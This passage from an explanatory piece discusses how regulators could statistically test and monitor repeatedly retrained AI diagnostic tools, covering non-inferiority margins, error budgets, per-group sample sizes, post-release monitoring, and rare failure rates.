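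This method measures only the difference between two versions, so a regulator that also sets a maximum error rate still needs experts to judge some cases on which the versions agree. Balachandran also compares each version with the one it replaces. An error budget covers the whole series, but it limits only wrong verdicts, so the losses permitted at each update could still add up. The maker could avoid this by also running the original version on the same cases.

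Testing many groups also requires more data. If an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups, it has an 11% chance of passing all ten. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of small groups when they updated a model that reads handwritten digits. With only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, their procedure kept the old version every time, even in a set of runs where further training had raised average accuracy.

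### Monitoring after release

Hospitals that monitor a tool continuously face the same problem of repeated testing. If a hospital checks each week's new cases with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Balachandran's method avoids this by using a margin of error that stays valid however often the hospital checks, provided that conditions are stable. In simulations with sudden bursts of change, the margin failed to include the true difference about 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Restarting the calculation on recent data reduced this to 6.5%.

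*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate tests for whether the patients have changed and whether the model has got worse. A hospital can run the first test from its records, but the second needs correct diagnoses, which often arrive late or never. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) identifies the cost of expert answers as the main obstacle, and cites a 2021 review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

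### Rules a regulator could write

For a diagnostic tool that its maker retrains every three months, the rules might be:

1. The maker keeps the version that the authority first examined. It compares each new version with that one and with the best version approved since, using the same cases for all three.
2. In every group that the approval names, the new version must be non-inferior to both references by a margin of three points. Its error rate must also be below a fixed ceiling.
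3. The test cases come from patients seen after the maker has finished the new version. An outside body holds the answers and tells the maker only whether the version passed.
4. The chance of approving any unacceptable version between full reviews is at most 5%. Every attempt uses part of this budget, including failed ones.
5. The authority carries out a full review every two years, after which the budget starts again.

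The first rule limits the total loss in each group to about three points however many updates follow, whereas the cumulative check that Schnurr proposed for the EU would test for such losses only periodically. Under the second rule, a version has to pass in every group, so the maker does not have to divide the error rate among the groups, as Zhang and colleagues explain. With eight attempts in two years, the error rate for each attempt is about 0.6%, so by the table above the maker needs about 740 new cases from each group every three months.

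That is feasible for a large company with a tool for a common condition. A small company with a tool for a rare disease could not collect that many cases, so it would have to update less often or accept a wider margin. Either seems better than a lenient test that approves nearly everything.

The test update would have at most about a 0.6% chance of passing, because it raises the error rate in the affected group by three points, which equals the margin. An update that raised the group's error rate by two points would pass more often. A regulator that considered a two-point increase unacceptable would need a narrower margin and more cases.

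### Unusual patients and rare disasters

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the product will be used on. A version can pass on a test set from university hospitals and still do badly in rural clinics, and adding more cases from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. A regulator can require cases from a random sample of the places that use the product. Group limits also protect only the groups they name. Reading the negative flips may reveal other groups that need limits.

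Rare, severe failures need different evidence. If a version handles *n* test cases without a particular failure, its maker can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a fatal dosing error occurs less than once in 100,000 uses, the maker would need about 300,000 cases without one, and a new set of that size after every update. It can learn more by testing deliberately difficult cases and investigating near misses. It can also set a fixed dose limit outside the model, where retraining cannot change it.
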